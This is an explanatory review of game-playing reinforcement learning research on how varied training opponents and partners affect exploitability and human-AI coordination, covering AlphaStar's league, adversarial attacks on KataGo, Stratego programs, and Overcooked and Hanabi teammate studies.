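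| Type | Number | Opponents | Returns to the imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35%), all past players (50%), past exploiters and main players it can no longer beat (15%) | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their older copies if the current ones are too strong | Every time it adds a copy to the league |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | A quarter of the times it adds a copy |

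Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. Neither type has to play well overall. Restarting an exploiter from the imitating network makes its next attack more likely to differ from its last.

When a main agent plays past members of the league, it chooses each one with a probability proportional to

(1 − *x*)<sup>*p*</sup>,

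where *x* is its win rate against that player and *p* is a positive number. Suppose an agent wins 99% of its games against 899 past players but only 10% against one other. If it chose evenly, it would meet the difficult player once in 900 games. With *p* = 2, the difficult player has a weight of 0.81 and all the others together have 0.09, so the agent meets it in 90% of these games. A rare trick that barely affects the agent's average result therefore dominates its training until it learns an answer.

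### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a smaller experiment, with one map, one race and a shorter training run.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Score of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

The Elo column shows the main agents' ratings against a fixed group of test opponents, so it measures average strength. Adding both kinds of exploiter gained 284 points. On this paper's scale, a lead means fewer wins than the same lead in standard Elo, and 284 points corresponds to winning 67% or 76% of games, depending on which of the paper's two versions of the formula is used. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test opponents, because 20 of the 57 were league exploiters from the full-size run, and only the third league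 had practised against league exploiters.

The last column is closer to a worst-case measure. Each league plays the mixture of its members that is hardest for a rival league to exploit, and the score is the expected result. Exploiters made a much bigger difference to this score. However, the score measures the whole league, and the AlphaStar that played people online was a single main agent for each race. A league can be hard to exploit because its members cover one another's weaknesses, which doesn't help a main agent that plays alone.

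A second experiment left out the exploiters and changed only how the main agents chose opponents. The last column gives an agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it beat least often, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | About 70% |
| Past versions, hardest most often | 1273 | About 70% |
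| Half self-play, half hardest past versions | 1540 | 71% |

In AlphaStar's experiments, training against mixed opponents gave the highest Elo rating, only 21 points above self-play. But the self-play agent typically had a past version that beat it more often than not, while the mixed-opponent agent won 71% of games even against its most difficult predecessor. Training only against old versions also kept agents from forgetting how to beat them, but left the agents much weaker on average. The comparison with self-play is the clearest sign in AlphaStar's results that varied opponents can improve the worst case while hardly changing the average, although the worst case here covers only the agent's own past versions.

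Human games mattered more than the choice of opponents. Without them, the agent's rating was 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. Imitation alone brought it to 936, and reinforcement learning from that starting point brought it to 1020. Adding a penalty for moving away from human play raised the rating to 1400, and adding rewards for following human strategies raised it to 1540. The agent learns skill as well as variety from human games, so most of this improvement isn't evidence for diversity. But the rewards mainly made the agent practise many different strategies, and they added 140 points, about as many as either kind of exploiter did.

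### How exploitable was AlphaStar?

AlphaStar's final version played people on the game's official online service, where it reached the top league, Grandmaster, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. It used anonymous accounts, so nobody could prepare for it or knowingly play it repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues write that testing under these conditions does not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar over many games. They stopped an earlier round of tests after players identified AlphaStar's account.

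Evidence about the worst case therefore comes from inside the league. Main exploiters became less successful as training went on, and the main agents improved against 17 test strategies they had never practised against, such as early attacks with aircraft. The exploiters supplied the league's variety. About 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles included an exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents, which mostly just improved during training.

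The main exploiters may have won less often because few weaknesses were left, or because they weren't good at finding them. Each trained for a limited time before starting again. They also began from a network that imitated people and were penalized for departing from human play, so they were well suited to finding weaknesses that a human opponent might use. They were much less likely to find a strategy that no person would think of, the kind that defeated KataGo.

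### Attacking a Go program that trained against itself

KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. It can compete with top professionals even without looking ahead, so it would seem unbeatable to human opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how a team trained attackers against it.

1. The attacker starts with a random network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. A random start encourages it to look for weaknesses, where a copy of KataGo's own network might simply have become a slightly better Go player.
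2. When the attacker looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Ordinary self-play would assume that the opponent thinks like the attacker.
3. Training uses only the attacker's moves, so it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. Whenever the attacker wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo or one that searches further.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing when a pass could lose it the game, and trained a second attacker.

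This attacker used the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them completely. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, then surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't defend it until it is too late to save it. The attacker won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo simulated 4,096 lines of play per move, and 72% of games when KataGo simulated 10 million. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

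If KataGo lost all 973 of those games and won the other 27, the attacker gained about 0.95 points per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Equilibrium play would average 0 over games with both colours, so KataGo's exploitability at this level of search is at least about 0.95. KataGo is one of the strongest Go players in the world, but by this measure it was nearly as exploitable as someone who always throws rock in rock-paper-scissors, whose exploitability is 1.

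Go programs other than KataGo are vulnerable too. The same attack beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts can learn to play it themselves. Timbers and colleagues separately trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero, and it won 65% of games when the copy searched 800 lines per move.

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether a Go program could learn to resist such attacks. Go should be a favourable setting for a defence because the programs are far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and novices can learn to spot the danger to a ring quite easily.

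The first defence was already part of KataGo's training. Since December 2022, a small share of its self-play games has started from positions based on the cyclic attack. The resulting networks never lost to the original attacker. The second defence was a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained until it could beat the improved KataGo or ran out of computing time. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

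For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The team estimates that the new program plays as well as the best humans when it searches 32,768 lines per move.

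They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's lines per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 91% | 512 |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, last attacker of the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
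| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

All but one of these attacks used some kind of ring. The exception, in the first row, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from taking one back. Like the separately trained attacker from the nine-round test, this attack worked much less well when KataGo searched further.

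The nine-round defence improved KataGo's worst case. The win rate of the separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 lines. The original KataGo lost about 97% of its games with that much search. But the last attacker in the series, trained with 26% of the defender's computing power, still won 42% of its games when KataGo searched 65,536 lines. Making attacks require more computing power is useful, but this defence left KataGo far from unexploitable.

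In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attackers to its training, but Tseng and colleagues still trained another attacker that won most of its games against the May 2024 network. These results don't cover later networks, which may be more robust, though the record up to May 2024 gives little reason to assume so.

### Was the training too uniform?

The transformer's failure suggests that the type of network doesn't explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays against itself always faces an opponent of the same strength and style, which does little to encourage exploration. It may settle on a method of judging whether groups are safe that works in all its own games but fails for rings. Neither side has learned to attack rings, so training doesn't correct the mistake.

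This is an argument by elimination, and other explanations remain. A much deeper transformer might not have the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues accept that the weakness could come from deep learning in general. They didn't run a direct test, which would require training a program that differed from KataGo only in having more varied opponents.

The arms race comes closest to such a test because its defender faced a series of opponents, but those opponents were not very varied. Each attacker started as a copy of the one before, and all nine built rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside. People find these variations subtle and no harder to deal with. KataGo learned to beat every earlier attacker in the series, usually losing only a few percent of games, but it didn't learn what the attacks had in common. The failure shows that a population can grow without covering more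 kinds of threat, but it doesn't show whether a more varied population would have worked.

Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for methods of attack that need less computing power, so that a defender could practise against far more attacks. In the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. They also suggest PSRO, which might discover cyclic attacks by itself and train the player to resist them. They list AlphaStar's league and *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, a 2022 workshop paper by Czempin and Gleave, as promising work on populations. But they did not try any population method on Go.

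In Go, a PSRO learner that starts from a strong network might keep making small improvements to its ordinary play instead of finding a cyclic attack. The original attackers started from random networks to avoid this. PSRO could also require too much compute to be practical. If each new member needed close to 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, as the cyclic attacker did, eight members would need more than KataGo itself.

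### Stratego without a population

Tseng and colleagues also suggested a method that doesn't use a population. DeepMind's program DeepNash plays Stratego, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. The pieces have different ranks, and a player learns the rank of an enemy piece only when two pieces fight. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how DeepNash learned through self-play with Regularized Nash Dynamics, a method that steers the policy towards an equilibrium. DeepNash reached the level of human experts without search.

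Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), also trained through self-play. The paper's description of the training includes no league, exploiters or store of old opponents. One network learns to arrange the pieces and another learns to move them, both from games that the current networks play against themselves. The main problem is that self-play in a game with hidden information tends to cycle through the same strategies, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

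Ataraxos avoids this by limiting each change to the policy in two ways. Let *π*(*a*) be the current probability of action *a*, and let *q*(*a*) be its estimated value. The updated probability is proportional to

[*e*<sup>*q*(*a*)</sup> *ρ*(*a*)<sup>*α*</sup> *π*(*a*)<sup>*β*</sup>]<sup>1/(*α*+*β*)</sup>,

where *ρ* is a fixed policy that moves at random. A larger *α* pulls the policy towards random play, and a larger *β* keeps it close to what it was, which makes the steps smaller. Ataraxos uses this formula directly when it chooses a move in a game. Its training applies the same two pulls to the move network through penalties.

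Rock-paper-scissors shows why both are necessary. Suppose a player throws rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each, and practises against itself. The best response is to switch entirely to paper, which starts the usual cycle. With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 1.5, the player moves to 53% rock, 28% paper and 19% scissors. The policy still circles the equal mixture but gets closer with each step. The table shows how its distance from the equal mixture changes once that distance is small.

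| *α* (pull towards random play) | *β* (pull towards current policy) | Change in distance per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | Grows by 7% |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | Grows by 4% |
| 0.05 | 5 | Shrinks by 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Shrinks by 20% |

Without a pull towards random play, the policy spirals outwards no matter how small the steps are. With a weak pull, it spirals inwards only if the steps are small, which makes progress slow. In general, the distance shrinks if *α*² + 2*αβ* is greater than 1/3.

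A strong pull toward random play does no harm in rock-paper-scissors, where random play is the equilibrium, but it would keep a Stratego program weak, because random moves are terrible in that game. Ataraxos therefore starts with a strong pull and large steps, and reduces both during training. Sokota and colleagues found that if they weakened the pull too quickly, the policy improved fast but lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

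The method seems to have prevented cycling. When Sokota and colleagues played 22 saved versions of an Ataraxos training run against one another, later versions generally beat earlier ones. AlphaStar's developers had relied on training against old opponents to prevent cycling.

Ataraxos has variety even though it has no population. It draws a new arrangement of pieces at random for every game, and people who played it found its arrangements less predictable than human ones. It protects its flag with bombs in only about two-thirds of games. The pull towards random play helps preserve this variety during training.

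### A champion looks for weaknesses

Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos in 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer won one game, drew four and lost 15. The games took place over three weeks to give him time to prepare, and he earned extra money for each win or draw. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so any weakness he found would remain in the next game.

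This is a better test of worst-case strength than AlphaStar's anonymous games. Niemeijer had even more time to learn in a series of Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces per side. He first played 50 games against a version of Ataraxos that did not search, and lost 26 to 21 with three draws. He then played 50 against the version with search, which arranged its pieces with the same network and had a similar style, and lost 31 to 14 with five draws. Whatever he had learned didn't make up for the program's improvement.

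Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 in total, and its main training run took a week on 16 graphics processors. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a Stratego website in 2022, but according to Sokota and colleagues, few strong players still used the site and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met. The two programs have never played each other; DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works.

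A similar result comes from Generals.io, an online war game in which players see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program by plain self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. It ranked first every week during two months of public play and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. So very high average strength in games with hidden information doesn't require a league, though AlphaStar's league may still have been necessary for StarCraft II, a far more complicated game.

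### People and trained attackers

Sokota and colleagues report no test of Ataraxos against an attacker trained to exploit it, so its exploitability is unknown. The evidence about the three programs' worst-case performance comes from very different tests.

| Program | Trained against | Hardest test of the worst case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | A varied league | Exploiters inside the league | They did worse over time |
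| KataGo | Itself | Separately trained attackers | They won about 97% of games |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Itself and a series of similar attackers | The last attacker of the series, and one trained separately | The last of the series won 42%; the separate one won 81%, but only 4% when KataGo searched further |
| Ataraxos | Itself, with limited updates | A champion with 20 games to adapt | He won one game |

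This table doesn't show that Ataraxos is less exploitable than KataGo. KataGo would very likely have passed a test like Niemeijer's too, since it is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. People can use the cyclic attack now, but they learned it from a program that had trained against KataGo for a long time, an opportunity a champion doesn't have in twenty games.

Ataraxos might do better against a trained attacker because its training aims at an equilibrium, and a player that varies its arrangements and moves gives an attacker fewer chances to set up the same mistake every time. But Sokota and colleagues saw how easily self-play can produce narrow habits. When they removed the term that keeps the search close to the trained policy, Ataraxos became weaker than it was with no search. They explain that the search had begun to exploit quirks of its own network that other opponents don't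 share.

The missing experiment is to train the same kind of attacker, with the same budget, against players that differ only in the variety of their practice opponents. Running it on AlphaStar would be expensive, because each of its 12 agents needed 32 specialised chips for 44 days. Stratego would be much cheaper, and the code for Ataraxos, which plays it, is public. An attacker would cost no more than $400 if it needed 5% of Ataraxos's training budget, about the share that was enough against the defended KataGo when it searched 512 lines of play per move.

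## Do varied training partners make an AI a better teammate for people?

In a cooperative game, an ordinary stranger can expose an AI's weakness without trying, whereas an attacker needs long training to find one in KataGo. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain why with two tiny games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the program would get 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the program makes the move that would earn both players 8 points if its partner played perfectly, but they get 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

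A program that has only practised with itself may work badly with a new partner even when the partner makes no mistake. For example, it might always keep left in a corridor and then meet someone who always keeps right. Researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" for working well with a new partner without practising together first.

### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) reduce the problem to a single choice in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They earn the lever's points only if they both pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9.

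A program that trains by self-play learns to pull a 1-point lever, because it always matches itself and 1 is more than 0.9. It settles on one of the nine at random, so two programs from separate training runs match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 points on average. If both had pulled the odd lever, they would have earned 0.9 every time. Suppose a stranger pulls the odd lever with probability *q* and otherwise picks one of the nine at random. Pulling the odd lever then earns 0.9*q* on average and pulling any other earns (1 − *q*)/9, so the odd lever is better when *q* is above about 11%.

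Other-Play is a version of self-play that finds the odd lever. In each practice game, it shuffles the labels of everything in the game that is interchangeable, separately for each player. It looks for the policy *π* that maximises

average over relabellings *φ* of *J*(*π*, *φ*(*π*)),

where *J* is the team's score. A policy that always pulls lever 3 now has a partner that pulls any of the nine 1-point levers, so it earns 0.11. The odd lever pays a different amount from the rest, so the shuffle leaves it alone and pulling it earns 0.9.

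A varied set of partners doesn't solve this game. If we train many partners by self-play, each settles on a 1-point lever, and none of them pulls the odd lever. An agent that trains with all of them can do no better than guess. Hu and colleagues got poor results when they trained a population on a larger game, and they later pointed out that this approach was bound to fail on the levers.

Variety helps if the game has several rounds and the agent can see what its partner does. Over ten rounds, an agent that has trained with stubborn partners of all nine kinds can guess once and then copy its partner's lever. With a new stubborn partner, it earns 1/9 + 9 = 9.11 points on average, slightly more than the 9 points two players would earn by always choosing the odd lever. But if two of these agents play together and start with different levers, they swap levers every round and never match. An agent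 that has only practised with partners who never adapt may similarly fail to match a person who does adapt.

### Hanabi

The larger game was Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank and try to play the cards of each colour in order. A perfect score is 25. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. The table shows agents' scores with a partner from their own training run and with partners from other runs.

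| Training | Same run | Different runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play, also predicting which of its own cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play, with the same predictions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first agents had developed private codes. One used a hint about the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it as a sign to play the second card. Other-Play removed much of this private signalling, but so did the prediction task, which encourages agents to rely on the literal information a hint gives about the cards.

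Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The person playing with the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 shuffled decks, and the person playing with the self-play agent scored higher on three. An earlier agent, programmed by hand to work with humans, averaged about 15 points, so Other-Play only roughly matched it.

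### Overcooked

Other-Play requires someone to list the game's symmetries in advance. That is easy for the colours in Hanabi, but many conventions don't come from an exact symmetry. In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, one route around a kitchen may be slightly shorter than the other, but people still take both.

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked for research. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is directly ahead. The five original kitchens pose different problems.

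- In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other.
- In Coordination Ring, they have to agree on a direction around a small loop.
- In Counter Circuit, the loop is longer, and passing onions across the counter in the middle saves time.
- In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and deliver a soup alone.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for different jobs.

The researchers compared agents trained by self-play to agents trained alongside an imitation of human players. To make the imitation, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network to copy the players' moves. Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, and each person played with only one type of agent. Teams with the agent trained alongside the imitation scored higher in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

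The self-play agents failed in ways one would expect from the lever game. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. If the person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In Coordination Ring, they acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept walking into anyone who didn't until that person gave way.

Carroll and colleagues also tested a population of agents, which did no better than self-play. The agents trained with one another, and training repeatedly replaced the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. In a cooperative game this pushes the agents towards the same habits, so even a large population can end up with a single convention.

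### Partners from different stages of training

Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) trains the partners separately. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random start so that they would settle on different conventions. They saved a copy of each agent at the start of training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. This gave them 96 partners of very different skill without extra training. They then trained one new agent with all of these partners, whose behavior was fixed, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

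To find out which kind of variety mattered, the researchers removed the early versions of the partners and varied the design of the partners' networks. The table gives the average number of soups per game with three kinds of unfamiliar partner.

| Training partners | Imitation of people | Trained agents | Untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Final versions, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
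| All three stages (FCP) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three stages, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Training with the partners' early versions more than doubled the agent's score with the human imitation, but training with 32 experts that had separately learned conventions did not help much. One likely reason is that people in Overcooked spend much of the time standing still. Expert partners never do this, so an agent trained only with experts has no practice working around it.

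Strouse and colleagues tested the agents with 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games across five kitchens with changing partners. People delivered more soups with FCP than with self-play agents, agents from a jointly trained population, or an agent trained with an imitation of a human. They also delivered more with FCP than with the version of it that lacked early partners. This last comparison is especially useful because the two agents differed only in the variety of their training partners.

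People also preferred FCP to every alternative. In kitchens with two pots, it divided its visits between them much as people did. About 56% of its visits were to the pot it used most, compared with 57% for people, while the other agents used one pot far more than the other. People's preferences didn't always match the scores, though. They liked the agent trained with a human imitation better than the agent from the jointly trained population, although teams with either agent delivered about the same number of soups.

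FCP beat the human imitation, but Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and trained the imitation on half of them. The result therefore doesn't show that FCP would beat an agent with plenty of human data.

### Making partners different on purpose

FCP leaves the differences between conventions to chance. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) mentions two methods that reward partners for differing. One of them, Maximum Entropy Population (MEP), gives a larger bonus when the action probabilities, averaged across all partners, are more even. If one cook always fetches onions and another always fetches plates, the average is half and half, which earns the full bonus for two actions. But two cooks who each toss a coin to choose between onions and plates have the same average and earn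 the same bonus, so MEP can reward partners for acting randomly as well as for differing from each other.

The other method, LIPO, rewards partners for scoring badly with one another. This can teach agents to sabotage strangers, as in the kitchen with the blocked plate dispenser. CoMeDi also looks for partners with low joint scores, but tries to prevent sabotage with "mixed play". In these practice games, an agent starts from a situation it reached partly with a stranger and then has to score well with a copy of itself. An agent that ruins the kitchen whenever it detects a stranger would lose points here.

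A population contains only the partners someone has trained. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GAMMA, a method that generates new partners without training each one. One network compresses records of a partner's play into a short list of numbers, and another turns such a list back into a policy. Choosing new numbers produces a new partner, such as one whose style falls between two existing ones. The model can learn from simulated partners or from a few dozen recorded human games.

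All these partners are still trained to score as many points as possible, but people may have other goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves, so partners trained only for points always cook onions. When a person who prefers tomatoes plays with an FCP agent, the agent spoils the tomato soup. The paper's method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives each training partner its own hidden rewards for events in the kitchen, much as reward randomisation does in the stag hunt.

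Teiletche and colleagues found a similar narrowness with partners that followed simple scripts. When the partner only served soup, an ordinary self-play agent put no onions in the pots, so the team had nothing to serve. When the partner filled the pots but never started them cooking, the self-play agent picked up a plate 22 times per game and served no soup. An agent trained with *PopGen*'s partners, which a language model invents, added about five onions per game with the first partner but still delivered fewer than one soup per game with the second.

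### Newer methods

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), a method that varies training partners by penalizing them for getting close to a situation picked from earlier games. The partner must then find another way to do the job, such as taking a different route to the pot. Over time, the method learns not to block situations the job requires, such as picking up a plate. The main agent trains half the time with these partners and half the time with copies of itself, and isn't told which situations are blocked.

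The effect is clearest in a game where four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must reach four different goals. They can divide the goals in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, all equally good. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs. FCP raised the second score to 236, and SBC to 957.

In Overcooked, the methods had the following average scores when Kang and colleagues paired agents from separate runs of the same method.

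| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| MEP | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| GAMMA | 74 | 142 | 182 | 129 |
| FCP | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| SBC | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

FCP, the oldest and simplest of the three population methods here, beat MEP and GAMMA in every kitchen. SBC did better still, mostly because of its blocked partners. Without them, its score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38, close to that of plain self-play. However, the researchers tuned SBC separately for each game and used published settings for the other methods, so the gaps in the table may be too large.

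Forty people then played one-minute games in all five original kitchens without knowing which method they were playing with. Teams with SBC had the highest average score in every kitchen and the fewest collisions per soup delivered. People also rated the games with SBC the smoothest.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) presented another new method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), which came out ahead in a study with 73 people. Like FCP, CECP uses partners from different stages of training, but every agent trains in many randomly generated kitchens. The agent also learns to predict what will happen next in the kitchen, which requires guessing what its partner will do.

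Each person played in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, with one game alongside a partner trained by each of six methods, including FCP, MEP and CoMeDi. CECP had the highest average score, although it had never trained in either kitchen, while FCP, MEP and CoMeDi had trained in the kitchen they played in. People rated CECP as the most adaptable and least frustrating partner, and said it got in their way less than the others did. CECP differs from FCP in several respects, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of varied partners. The next section covers the effect of varied kitchens.

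CECP's behaviour shows that an agent can learn from partners of different skill to adapt to the partner it has. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent holds an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion and a pot further away contains two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearest pot and leave the last onion to the partner. With a poorly trained one, it tends to walk to the other pot and complete that soup itself.

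### The same partners, a different learner

To use what it has learned from varied partners, an agent must work out what kind of partner it has now. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. CooT is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It reads a record of its last five games with the current partner and predicts the move that an agent trained specifically for that partner would make.

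CooT learned from games with the partners that HSP had created, so both methods used the same variety of partners. An HSP agent can use information only from the current game, while CooT can also use previous ones. Wang and colleagues had 36 people play Coordination Ring with four agents, eight games in a row with each. One of the four only copied the moves of the specially trained agents. The table compares these results with an earlier test in the same kitchen, which used ten simulated partners that none of the agents had met.

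| Agent | Score with simulated partners | Score with people | Rating as a teammate | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 41.1 | 40.5 | 2.7 | 5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 53.0 | 3.4 | 8 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 18 |
| Copying | 26.2 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 5 |

With people, CooT scored over 50% more than HSP, although both learned from the same set of partners, so more variety can't explain the difference. Playing eight games in a row with the same person favors an agent that remembers earlier games, so CooT's lead might be smaller with a partner it plays with only once. When the researchers suddenly switched its simulated partner, CooT needed one to six games to recover.

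### Do simulated partners predict results with people?

The agents rank very differently in the first two columns of scores. HSP came first with simulated partners and last with people. The order of the top three in simulation means little, because their scores were close and HSP's varied by about 10 points between training runs. But the copying agent was clearly the worst in simulation, and it did better than HSP with people.

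The Hanabi results show a similar problem. The self-play agent that was later tested with the board game club averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Other-Play agents averaged 22.07 with one another, in a somewhat harder test that also mixed different network designs. Those averages are close, but the self-play and Other-Play agents' scores with people were more than six points apart. Agents from separate runs of one method can share habits that no human has, so they may cooperate well with one another and still confuse people.

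People also adapt, which simulated partners rarely do. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) studied a simulated robot that helps someone put two objects where they belong in a virtual house. One robot trained with a single partner, and another trained with three: one that moved the first object, one that moved the second and one that moved both. Both robots were then tested with a group of simulated partners, most of them unfamiliar. Teams with the first robot finished the job 51% of the time, and teams with the second finished it 72% of the time. This looks like strong evidence for training with varied partners.

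Thirty people then controlled the partner, and every team finished every time. People took 1,253 steps on average when they worked alone, 937 with the robot that had trained with one partner, and 1,015 with the robot that had trained with three. The difference between the robots was not statistically significant. Puig and colleagues saw people guess what the robot was about to do and change their own plans, or step aside to let it pass. This helped the less flexible robot out of situations where a simulated partner would have got stuck. The robot that had trained with one partner had also saved its simulated partners slightly more time on average, so not every simulated measure was misleading.

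Carroll and colleagues also found that self-play agents in Overcooked were at less of a disadvantage with people than with a model that imitated people. People learned the agents' odd habits and worked around them. A score with people therefore depends on both how well the agent adapts to them and how easily they can adapt to it.

Imitations of people are also crude. Carroll and colleagues' imitations sometimes repeated one action forever, so the researchers made them move at random whenever they got stuck. Kang and colleagues used the same 2019 recordings for their imitations, as did Zhang and colleagues. In the CECP study, the imitation used as the test partner had learned from only three to five recorded games per kitchen.

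In several studies, the method that did best with simulated partners still did best with people. The winners were FCP, SBC and CECP, but each was the research team's own method, and a team has little reason to pay for a human study of a method that has already failed in simulation. FCP beat all its rivals in 2021 but lost to the new method in both 2026 studies that included it. Simulated partners seem good enough to reveal a large difference between methods, but not to rank methods that perform similarly.

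### Partners with human limits

Simmons and colleagues try to make simulated partners more humanlike without using recordings of people. Their agents play Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land gently between two flags. One player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

The simulated partners control the side thrusters and have human-like limits. A partner takes 80 to 110 milliseconds on average to process what it sees and another 60 to 80 to press a key, then needs a short recovery time before acting again. It also misses small changes in speed or tilt. Each partner has its own delays and thresholds, drawn from ranges that psychologists have measured in people. The variety comes from these limits, and every partner trains for the same reward.

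To check the result, the researchers compared 20 people, 45 limited agents and 45 ordinary agents, all playing alone. People pressed the side thrusters 0.9 times per second, the limited agents 1.6 times and the ordinary agents 6.1 times. Across 22 such measurements, the limited agents' overall distance from people was 4.1 and the ordinary agents' was 7.4. Two random halves of the human group were only 1.2 apart, so people and limited agents were still easy to tell apart. For example, the limited agents corrected a tilt after 131 milliseconds, while people took 286.

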